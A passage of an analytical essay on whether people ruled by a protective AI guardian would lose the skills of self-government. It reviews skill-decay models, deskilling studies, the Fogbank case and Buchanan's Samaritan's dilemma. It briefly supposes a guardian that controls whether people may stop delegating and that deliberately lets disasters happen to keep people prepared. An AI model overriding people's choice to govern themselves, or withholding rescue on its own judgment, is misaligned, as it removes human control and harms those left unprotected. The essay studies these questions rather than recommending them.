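Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner with AI eventually performs worse than the same learner would have done without it. This result is much less convincing for government, because it depends on unaided practice eventually leading to perfect skill, so that every learner would in time overtake any imperfect AI. No people has ever come near to governing perfectly. If a guardian always governed better than its ward could have, public services would stay excellent while the ward's own skill disappeared, and there would be no bad results to reveal the loss.

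### A threshold, and how much practice is enough

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use different equations and draw more alarming conclusions. They write H for human skill and D for the share of tasks delegated:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The number α is the speed of learning through practice, and β is the speed of forgetting. Practice helps in proportion to the skill people already have, so without ε a population with no skill could never learn anything. Park and colleagues set ε at 0.01 to represent a small capacity to relearn from nothing through education or training. Their equation for delegation is

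dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's skill, γ is how readily people switch to whichever does better, D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the pressure to do what others do. As long as K is below 1, this system also has two stable outcomes, one independent and one dependent.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with 50 runs at each level of AI skill, and averaged human skill over the last 20 steps. Human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's skill was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when the AI's skill was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. Human skill fell most steeply when the AI's skill was near 0.85, which they call a critical threshold but present as a hypothesis.

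In the equations, independence stays stable up to K = 1. The simulation has a sharp drop at 0.85 because random variation pushes people over the dividing line sooner. Everyone in the simulation starts with a skill of about 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of their tasks, and the threshold probably also depends on these starting values.

Park and colleagues then tested two remedies, setting the AI's skill at 0.9. When people had to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided, their skill ended at 0.305, compared with 0.159 under no rule. The paper reports this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but these people had still lost more than two-thirds of full skill. Compulsory practice had to reach 40 per cent of tasks before skill ended above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. The other remedy was an unreliable AI. Skill ended at 0.127 with an AI that never failed and at 0.346 with one that was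 unavailable in a quarter of the time steps, because people had to do the work themselves during each failure.

Those failures did no harm in the simulation, but a real guardian that stops catastrophes could do terrible harm by failing at random. Planned rehearsals, which Park and colleagues liken to fire drills, would be a much better way to get the same practice.

The figure for the 20 per cent rule is also hard to reconcile with the printed equation. The table shows the level at which people's skill would eventually settle if a rule fixed how much they delegated. The percentages were calculated for this report from the two skill equations, using Δ = 2 in the first, and Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01) in the second.

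| Share of tasks delegated | Final skill, Huang and Vishnoi | Final skill, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 93% |
| 20% | 67% | 85% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 80% | 11% | under 1% |

In the second model, practice outweighs forgetting at low skill only if people delegate less than α/(α + β) of their tasks, or 62.5 per cent. A rule that people do 20 per cent of their tasks themselves and leave the rest to the AI would therefore fail almost completely. The rule does better in the simulation, perhaps because the simulation includes a parameter for the scope of the AI's abilities, set to 0.7, that appears in neither printed equation. More practice preserves more skill in both models, but these numbers are not a sound basis for choosing a practice quota for a real population.

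### How long relearning would take

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as practically irreversible. They estimate that recovery takes about 1/(αε), or 2,000 time units with their baseline values. They conclude that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

Solving their equation gives a very different answer. This calculation is not in their paper. If people stop delegating entirely, so that D = 0, the time they need to get from skill H₀ to skill H₁ is

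t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))] / [α(1 + ε)]

Going from no skill to half of full skill with ε = 0.01 takes (ln 102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α. At α = 0.05 that is 92 time units, roughly a twentieth of the published estimate. The published estimate is calculated as if learning stayed at its very slow initial pace, but in this equation people learn faster as their skill returns, so growth is close to exponential at the start.

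Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues test how much ε matters and report a recovery time of 77.8 units. The exact solution gives 77.7 for a rise from 1 to 50 per cent, so their own simulation seems to contradict the figure of 2,000.

Recovery is also not especially slow compared with the loss. Under full delegation, skill would take about 154 units to fall from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and 121 units of undivided practice would bring it back to 90 per cent. Recovery would not take much longer after centuries of guardianship than after decades, because skill cannot fall below zero and the 92 units are counted from zero.

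The number of years depends on α, which nobody has measured for self-government. Park and colleagues got α = 0.013 when they fitted their model to mathematics scores from 15 countries. If that is a yearly rate, as the dates of the tests suggest, regaining half of full skill would take about 350 years. Yet schools teach each generation of children a fair amount of mathematics, starting from none, in about ten years. A rate fitted to slow changes in national averages is probably a poor estimate of how fast people can learn when they set out to.

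The trap therefore comes mainly from continued delegation. At D = 1 the practice term is zero, so people learn nothing, however able they are. Some of the simulations support this. They replace 2 per cent of the population at each step with newcomers who have the average skill at that time, which passes the decline on. When Park and colleagues instead gave each newcomer half of full skill, the population still became dependent, but more slowly.

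*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) supports this reading with a model in which practice closes the gap to full skill at a steady rate, even for someone with no skill left. In the model, people copy others who are getting better results. Someone who gives up AI starts unskilled, does poor work for a while and may well switch back before anyone wants to copy them. The population returns to independent work only if each person who gives up AI wins over, on average, more than one other person before switching back.

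In Lambiotte's main example, people who rely on AI go back to doing the work themselves only if the AI's work is worth less than 32 per cent of an expert's. Experts take up AI only if its work is worth more than their own. Between these two thresholds, both habits sustain themselves, so a population could rely for ever on an AI that did the job half as well as its own experts once had. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower threshold from 32 to 49 per cent, while the speed of forgetting doesn't affect it. In a variant where people sometimes switch at random, a temporary boost to the AI's value was enough to cause lasting dependence. The boost lasted about 16 weeks, if people reconsider their choice weekly.

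Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, find a similar gap. In the simplest version of their model, most people switch to AI when its value reaches 0.925 of full human skill, and switch back only when it has dropped to 0.325. The gap narrows considerably when people keep to their choices long enough for those working alone to stay skilled. In one such case, the switching points are about 0.96 and 0.79. Lambiotte likewise finds, in one case, that a given amount of skill contributes about three times as much to a return to independence if it belongs to people who still work unaided. A ward that kept some practitioners in each field of government would therefore be better placed to govern itself again than its average skill suggested.

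These results all assume that practice helps beginners from the first day, but *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a case where it doesn't. In that model, once people's capacity drops below a critical level, it keeps falling to zero even after the AI has gone, and they need apprenticeships, protected practice or deliberate retraining to get back above that level. Politics might work the same way if a people's first attempts at governing themselves went so badly that nobody wanted to try again.

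### Adding a teacher

Practice is a poor way to learn from nothing, and it isn't how most people learn. A simple extension of Park and colleagues' equation, again not in their paper, is to add a teaching term τ(1 − H), where τ is the strength of instruction. Learners gain from it in proportion to what they don't yet know, whether or not they know anything already. With no delegation the equation becomes

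dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H) + τ(1 − H) = α(H + ε + τ/α)(1 − H)

Teaching therefore has the same effect as a larger ε. If ε is zero, a population with no skill can never recover it through practice alone, but with teaching, skill starts rising from zero at rate τ. The time to reach half of full skill is then ln(2 + α/τ)/(α + τ). At α = 0.05, this is about 45 time units if teaching is a tenth as strong as practice, which is half the time needed with Park and colleagues' ε and no teaching. If teaching is as strong as practice, it takes 11.

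To recover a skill, the population needs something to learn from, such as records, a few remaining experts or the guardian itself, but it doesn't need to have kept any of the skill. This removes the main reason in these equations for thinking that a skill could be lost for good.

Teaching helps less while people still delegate everything. Skill then settles at τ/(τ + β), which is only 14 per cent if τ is 0.005. Huang and Vishnoi tested something similar by letting learners study the AI's work as it did their tasks. If the effect of this study is half as strong as that of decay, and the AI's skill is 0.9, the learner remains dependent but ends up with 30 per cent of full skill instead of none.

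The teaching term probably overstates what teaching can do in politics. It implies that enough instruction could give anyone full skill without practice, which may be nearly true of tax law but is surely false of calming an angry assembly. Mill's comparison with carpentry applies to the second kind of skill.

### When the AI is better than everyone

The models so far mostly describe an AI that the best people can still match. A guardian fit to protect a civilisation might govern better than any person could learn to (K > 1 in Park and colleagues' notation).

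In a fully skilled population that delegates almost nothing, delegation changes at the rate γ(K − 1). When K is below 1, this rate is negative, so delegation dies out and the population stays independent. When K is above 1, the rate is positive. The first few people to consult the AI get better results, others follow, and practice declines. Park and colleagues note that full dependence is then the only stable outcome. Huang and Vishnoi get the same result for a perfect AI, and so does Lambiotte once AI work is worth more than an expert's.

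The three models agree partly because they all assume that people choose whether to delegate based on results. If a rule limits delegation, people delegate up to the limit and stop, and skill settles at the level the limit allows, however good the AI is. With a limit of 20 per cent, skill settles at 67 per cent of its full level in one model and 85 per cent in another.

If the AI is better than the best people, a rule requiring people to practise would have to be permanent, because the population would start sliding back into dependence whenever the rule lapsed. A temporary rule can be enough if the AI is worse than the best people, since a long enough period of compulsory practice can bring the population past the threshold beyond which it stays independent without the rule.

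A strong enough wish to self-govern could replace a rule limiting delegation. Huang and Vishnoi consider learners who assign a penalty λ to each delegated task because they care about keeping their own skill. When the AI is perfect, these learners cut back on delegation whenever (1 − θ)² is less than λ, where θ is their skill as a fraction of full skill. A penalty of 0.04 is enough for people with more than 80 per cent of full skill to prefer doing the work themselves, and a penalty of 0.25 is enough for anyone above 50 per cent. A people that valued governing itself could therefore stay independent beside a perfect guardian, as long as its skill had not already fallen too far. Huang and Vishnoi also suggest making learners quicker to react when the AI does worse than they do, but this would not help with a guardian that never does worse.

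### From skilled people to a working government

These models rest on rather little data. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate their parameters, but their worked example uses invented figures. Park and colleagues fitted their rate of forgetting to single measurements from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, and used internet access as a stand-in for delegation in the school data. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold or the two stable outcomes.

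Finding out which side of the dividing line a population is on would require testing people without the AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" assessments and treat the change in unaided performance over time as the warning sign. A teacher can run such a test with an essay, but testing a currency or a court system this way is much harder because the test would affect everyone who depends on it.

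The models also describe individual skills, and a government depends on more than the average skill of its citizens. This makes recovery easier in one respect, because a country needs only a limited number of good judges and engineers. But it also needs working institutions, which people can't build by practising alone.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) comes closer to this with a model of the general knowledge that a society shares. People maintain that knowledge through their own efforts to learn. If accurate AI advice makes them cut those efforts sharply enough, the shared knowledge eventually vanishes, even though each person still gets excellent advice. Better ways of pooling what people know make the collapse less likely. According to a summary from MIT, the remedy is to ban such AI until public knowledge has recovered, and then to cap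 its accuracy permanently. For a guardian meant to protect people from catastrophe, limiting which decisions it takes seems more sensible than making it less accurate.

In all of these models, people who want to stop delegating can do so, because the AI has no power to overrule them. A ward under a ruling guardian might first need the guardian's agreement, and until it got that agreement, the guardian would choose D.

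## What studies show about losing and regaining skills

The models in the previous section depend on measured rates of forgetting and relearning, but researchers have measured forgetting much more often. Their studies cover both the loss of a skill, as when an experienced doctor gets worse after working with an AI, and the failure to acquire one, which may happen when a student lets an AI do the exercises. Under a long guardianship, people who had once governed would gradually lose the skill, and after a lifetime everyone left would be someone who had never acquired it.

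*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the expertise people already have and the formation of new expertise. Companies' records of AI use mostly show skilled people completing tasks, and provide little evidence of whether anyone is learning to do the work alone. Fan notes that societies have historically recovered from technological change by forming new skills. If so, damage to skill formation is more serious than the loss of existing expertise, because it removes the usual way of recovering.

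### Experts who rely on a machine

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

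Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection rates, but other explanations remain. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI, and busier doctors may find less. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, which would happen if those high rates had been partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation and calls the result an early signal.

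One Polish figure is especially hard to interpret. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked beneficial in earlier trials partly because exposure to it had made doctors worse at the unaided work it was compared with. But perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time to look for them.

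Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing what happens when doctors stop using AI. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' detection rate after they stopped using AI was no better or worse than before they had it.

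Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary loss would be encouraging for a people that wanted to govern itself again, but the Norwegian trial does not show a recovery. Nobody measured the doctors' unaided work during the AI phase, so there may have been no dip to recover from. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, and they may have largely ignored it. The trial is also too small to rule out lasting harm. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one.

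A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years with AI in use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this reassuring. But doctors also improve with ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out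 the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some of the pilots may always have been weak at these tasks. Park and colleagues nevertheless treated a 38 per cent failure rate from this line of research as a 38 per cent loss of skill, on the grounds that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. But the share of pilots who failed does not show how much skill each had lost. The simulator results do suggest that manual skills last better than mental ones, which is a concern for self-government because governing is mostly mental work.

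### Learners who never acquire the skill

Most experiments with recent AI test people who are still learning. The largest classroom trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place in a Turkish high school with nearly a thousand students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. During practice, some classes had only their books, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that had been given the correct solutions and offered hints instead of answers.

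Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with books, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. They did not think they had learned any less. Those with the hint-giving tutor did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam. Bastani and colleagues found that the ordinary chatbot's errors explained little of the harm, even though it answered correctly only about half the time. Students had mostly relied on it instead of working through the problems themselves, often just asking for the answer. An aligned guardian that never made a mistake could therefore do the same harm if it simply supplied answers.

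Students took the exam right after the practice, so it measured what they picked up in one sitting, and nobody checked whether those who fell behind caught up later. The tutor that gave hints prevented the loss, but its students learned no more than those with a textbook, despite doing better in practice.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within a quarter of an hour. In their first experiment, adults worked on twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then on three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5, and lost it without warning, solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the rules for excluding participants had probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. When Liu and colleagues repeated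 the experiment with 585 people, testing everyone's ability beforehand, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. All of them already knew how to do simple fractions, and a quarter of an hour is very unlikely to have erased that skill. The result probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort more than lost skill.

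*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, and they scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz straight afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the other group running into more errors and fixing them alone. If the same is true of politics, people whose guardian prevents their errors would lose practice at correcting them.

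Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Four programmers who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two others had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are far too small to support a recommendation, but the pattern matches the results of the fraction experiment.

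Other trials found little or no harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to an AI assistant did not significantly reduce later unaided scores, although people who took whole answers from it tended to score lower. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that less educated participants kept a small part of their gain when they answered questions about the same task without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that customer-support agents who had worked with AI also kept part of their improvement during system outages. An assistant can evidently teach people a task as well as do it for them, and may do both at once. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had never asked.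 But those who asked may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

The most worrying evidence about a generation's skills comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their homework time fell by 30 per cent, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores fell by 18 per cent in high school entrance exams and by 24 per cent in college entrance exams, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. The losses were largest in the social sciences.

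The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* notes that all the students came from one county and that they took up AI on their own. Strömberg and colleagues compared students who started at different times, which accounts for fixed differences between them but not for a student who turns to AI after losing interest in school. Still, the losses grew over two years, which is hard to explain as a brief effect of losing the tool mid-task. Parents and teachers who saw good homework marks would also have had no warning of these losses.

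### How fast a lost skill comes back

None of these researchers took the AI away from people whose skill had clearly fallen and measured how long they took to recover it. The best evidence on relearning comes from older research on memory and practice.

In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. He measured the time saved in relearning as a share of the original learning time and called this the savings. If a list took ten minutes to learn and seven to relearn, the savings were 30 per cent. His savings fell from 58 per cent after 20 minutes to about a third after a day and 21 per cent after a month. The measure detects traces of learning that a person can no longer recall at will, so someone who seems to have forgotten everything may still relearn faster than a beginner.

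In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and got similar results. Results from two people memorising nonsense are a narrow basis for conclusions about government. But nonsense is probably among the easiest things to forget, so people should save more time when relearning meaningful knowledge.

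Harry Bahrick's *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984) supports that guess. He tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier, most of whom had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then stayed about level for up to 30 years. Those who had learned more at school still knew more decades later. In the two mathematical models, by contrast, people who delegate everything eventually lose all their skill. If political knowledge fades the way Spanish does, adults who had governed well before a guardian took over would keep a useful part of what they knew for most of their lives.

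People can lose much of their skill at a task when they stop practising. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combined 189 results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing right after training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer down to about the bottom 8 per cent. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, as with the pilots. Many people in such studies had trained only briefly, so experts would probably lose less.

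Retraining can restore a well-learned skill quickly. Edwin Fleishman and James Parker (1962) trained people for several weeks on a difficult simulated flying task and tested them again up to two years later. They had kept most of the skill, and a little practice brought back the rest. So if a guardian governed for ten years and then withdrew, the returning judges and ministers would be out of practice but would still have a large advantage over people who had never done the work.

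But savings in relearning time are lost when the person who first learned the skill dies. Someone who was 25 when the guardianship began would be 85 after 60 years, and their grandchildren would have no head start. The research on relearning therefore applies to guardianships of a few decades. After several centuries, everyone would be learning to govern for the first time, although the civilisation as a whole would be relearning it.

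Those generations could still learn as any beginner does. In one study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies on men, or 539 on women, to reach an adequate detection rate. Hospitals routinely provide that much practice. But experienced doctors supervised the trainees, and a protected people might have no experienced practitioners left.

### Fogbank

The United States had to recover a lost skill when it refurbished the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. The warhead contains a classified material code-named Fogbank, which a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had stopped making by about 1990. When the government needed more a decade later, the original production facility was gone. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the responsible agency had kept few records of the process,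 and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

The agency built a new facility and tried to reproduce the old method, but the material came out wrong. Auditors put the extra cost at nearly $70 million and the delay at a year or more, on top of the years already spent restarting production. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also published in 2009, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed. Modern suppliers removed the impurity by purifying the ingredient more thoroughly. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes of what they knew would have left it out.

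The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, within about 20 years, even though it was rich and had never stopped employing nuclear engineers and chemists. Individuals forget much more slowly. The people who had made Fogbank may have remembered their own jobs well after they left, but the organisation could no longer combine what they knew. A government could lose its working knowledge in the same way while most of its former officials were still alive and competent.

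A new team did eventually recover the process for making Fogbank, though nobody had fully understood it, not even its inventors. They could do so because they had old material to compare with their own and a clear test of whether a batch was good. An aligned guardian would keep far better records than the weapons agency did, and could preserve an account of everything people did before it took over. But courts and parliaments may depend partly on things that, like the impurity, went unnoticed by the people who relied on them.

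### From single tasks to government

The evidence that people lose skills when they delegate probably applies to government better than the evidence that they regain them. Delegating public decisions removes practice just as delegating fraction problems does, and under a guardian this would last far longer than the quarter of an hour in the fractions study. The skills that seem to fade fastest, such as keeping track of a situation and noticing failures, are ones a government needs every day.

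Recovery in these studies depends on quick, clear feedback and the chance to try again, which politics often lacks. A pilot in a simulator finds out within minutes that a turn was wrong. A finance minister may wait ten years to learn whether a tax reform worked, and even then economists will disagree. Slow and disputed feedback should make relearning slower, although it also slowed learning for every past government. Much of a minister's work is also getting other people to agree, comply or at least accept defeat, and people might not trust a country's officials even after all of them had been retrained.

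Government doesn't need everyone to be skilled, so a generation that scored 20 per cent lower on these tests on average could still contain plenty of able administrators. The danger would be greater if the loss affected nearly everyone who might have become one, and the Chinese averages don't show whether it did.

People are also poor judges of what they have lost. The Turkish students who learned less did not realise it, and those with the hint-giving tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A protected people might likewise watch their guardian govern for decades, agree with its reasoning, and conclude that they could do the same. They might then see no need to practise, or ask for power back long before they were ready. An exam at the end of the lesson was enough to show how much the students had learned, but testing a whole government without the AI would be much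 harder to arrange.

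## How expected rescue and outside rule affect effort, cooperation and the wish to govern

Even people who have kept their skill at governing may stop using it if they expect a guardian to rescue them whenever things go wrong. The American economist James Buchanan described the general problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*.

In Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma, a Samaritan gives money to someone who could work but doesn't. She would like him to work, and he probably would if she stopped giving, but she can't bear to watch him go hungry until he does. He knows this, so he has no reason to change. In what Buchanan called the active version, she prefers to give whatever he does. In the passive version, she would rather keep her money if he works, but she still gives if he doesn't. A backstop guardian would face the passive version, since it would prefer people to manage alone.

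### An example with numbers

The economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein restate the dilemma in terms of risk, in a passage discussed on the website Econlib. People who expect a bailout take fewer precautions. Suppose a disaster would cause a people losses of 10. Its chance is 50 per cent if they do nothing and 10 per cent if they prepare, which takes resources worth 2.

| Expected cost to the people | If they prepare | If they don't |
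|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 2 + 10% of 10 = 3 | 50% of 10 = 5 |
| Certain rescue | 2 | 0 |

Without a rescuer, people prepare because they expect to lose 3 in total if they do and 5 if they don't. If they are sure of rescue, they don't prepare, because they would lose 2 by preparing and gain nothing. Disasters then become five times as likely, and the guardian has to deal with all of them.

Preparing for a disaster is worthwhile when it costs less than the reduction in the disaster's probability multiplied by what people themselves would lose. In this example, preparing costs 2 and lowers the probability by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if people would lose more than 5, however large the disaster is. If a disaster would cost 1,000 and a guardian covered all but 6 of that, people would still prepare. A guardian can therefore protect people from ruin without making them careless,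 but if it covers all their losses, they will not prepare.

This favours a guardian that limits damage over one that prevents it. But the guardian can only stop a bomb in a city or let it go off, and if it stops the bomb, people lose nothing. The guardian could charge them for the rescue instead, although a fine for late parents at some Israeli day-care centres had an unexpected effect, described below.

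With the same numbers, the guardian has a reason not to want people to prepare at all if each rescue costs it less than 5, because total costs are then lowest when nobody prepares and the guardian steps in every time. A very capable guardian's costs would probably be far below that. Refusing to help would then make sense only if people's ability to look after themselves had value beyond preventing disasters. For example, they might one day have to manage without the guardian, or they might value governing themselves.

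Buchanan's own argument needs a similar assumption. As Alain Marciano explains in a ProMarket essay, Buchanan supposed that the Samaritan helps in order to change the other person's behaviour, and that she gets no satisfaction from giving or from seeing him better off. If she did, she might be content to support him for ever. The dilemma would disappear, but he would be just as dependent. An AI that cared only about people's comfort would likewise see no problem to solve.

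### Whether a guardian could let people fail

If the guardian does want people to be able to look after themselves, it would have to let some failures happen, and people would have to believe that it would. Buchanan thought most people had become too soft to refuse help, because they compare today's costs with today's benefits. They lacked what he called strategic courage, the willingness to accept the pain of refusing now so that people behave better later.

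Dughera and Marciano (2023), in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, built a formal model in which more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. They also found that the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that once the pattern is common, the few who behave differently do not do well enough to displace it. This is a problem for Hinton's proposal, since he values the mother precisely because she cannot ignore her baby's crying.

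An AI might be much more patient than a person, though. Suppose the risk in the example recurs every year and a rescue costs the guardian as much as the disaster would have cost the people. Preparation then reduces the total expected cost from 5 to 3 a year. If a single refusal costs 10 and convinces people to prepare from then on, the savings of 2 a year make up for it in five years. A guardian that cared about the next century's people as much as today's would readily accept that trade. But the people who drown in a flood that the guardian could have stopped do not benefit from better flood defences afterwards.

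Buchanan also suggested that institutions could take the place of courage. According to the abstract of Dughera and Marciano (2025), *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, he recommended an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that keep helpers from becoming personally involved. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* cites an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s as evidence that private organisations can adopt binding rules that ease the problem. Developers could go further with an AI by making it unable to step in below a certain level of damage, so that it would have no decision to make and would need no courage.

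Setting that level is hard. At today's population, Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity would allow more than a billion deaths. A guardian that let so many people die to keep the rest alert would hardly count as aligned. But a lower level would leave people fewer failures to learn from.

A fixed threshold for rescue also creates a perverse incentive if rescue above it is complete. People facing a problem just below the threshold would bear the whole loss, but if they let it grow slightly worse, the guardian would step in and they would lose nothing. The guardian could avoid this by leaving them with a loss at least as large as the threshold whenever it steps in.

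Even a guardian that could commit itself to withholding rescue might have trouble convincing anyone that it would. After two centuries of rescues, people would have good reason to doubt it, and they might believe it only after it had let a disaster happen. People who asked the guardian in calm times to let them fail will probably ask for help during a flood, and a guardian that acts on people's wishes would have to decide which request to follow.

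How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the prospect of help. Marciano thinks the dilemma is common in family life, welfare programmes and foreign aid, but acknowledges that the evidence is not always clear. People also have reasons to prepare that the example leaves out, such as wanting to avoid a house fire even when they are well insured.

### Villagers, firewood and late parents

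The example treats a people as one person deciding whether to prepare. In a real population, one person's effort barely changes the common risk, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others even when there is no guardian. A people that governs itself has to overcome this temptation and cooperate, and there is some evidence that rules imposed from outside make people less willing to cooperate.

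*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes an experiment with 112 villagers in rural Colombia. In each round, the eight members of a group privately chose how many months, from none to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting wood benefited the collector but eroded the soil and dirtied everybody's water. The group did best if everyone collected for one month. If everyone followed their own interest, each would collect for six months and earn only about a quarter of what they could have. The villagers played for real money and earned, on average, slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

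At first the villagers could not talk to each other, and they averaged about 4.4 months, which was more than was best for the group but less than self-interest predicts. After 8 to 11 rounds, the researchers let nine groups talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five groups still could not talk, but they now faced an official limit of one month, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a fine of 100 points for every month over the limit. The fine was too weak to make a selfish person obey the limit, but it should have been enough to make one cut back from six months to five.

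Under the limit, collecting fell below two months in the first round, then rose as villagers discovered how little a violation cost them. It averaged 4.13 months in the last three rounds, statistically no different from before the limit. Cardenas and colleagues measured each villager's restraint as the gap between the choice that would have paid the villager most and the choice actually made. In the regulated groups, this gap shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. In the groups that could talk, restraint grew, and collecting fell to about 3.5 months and stayed there. By the end, their members earned about 26 per cent more than those in the regulated groups.

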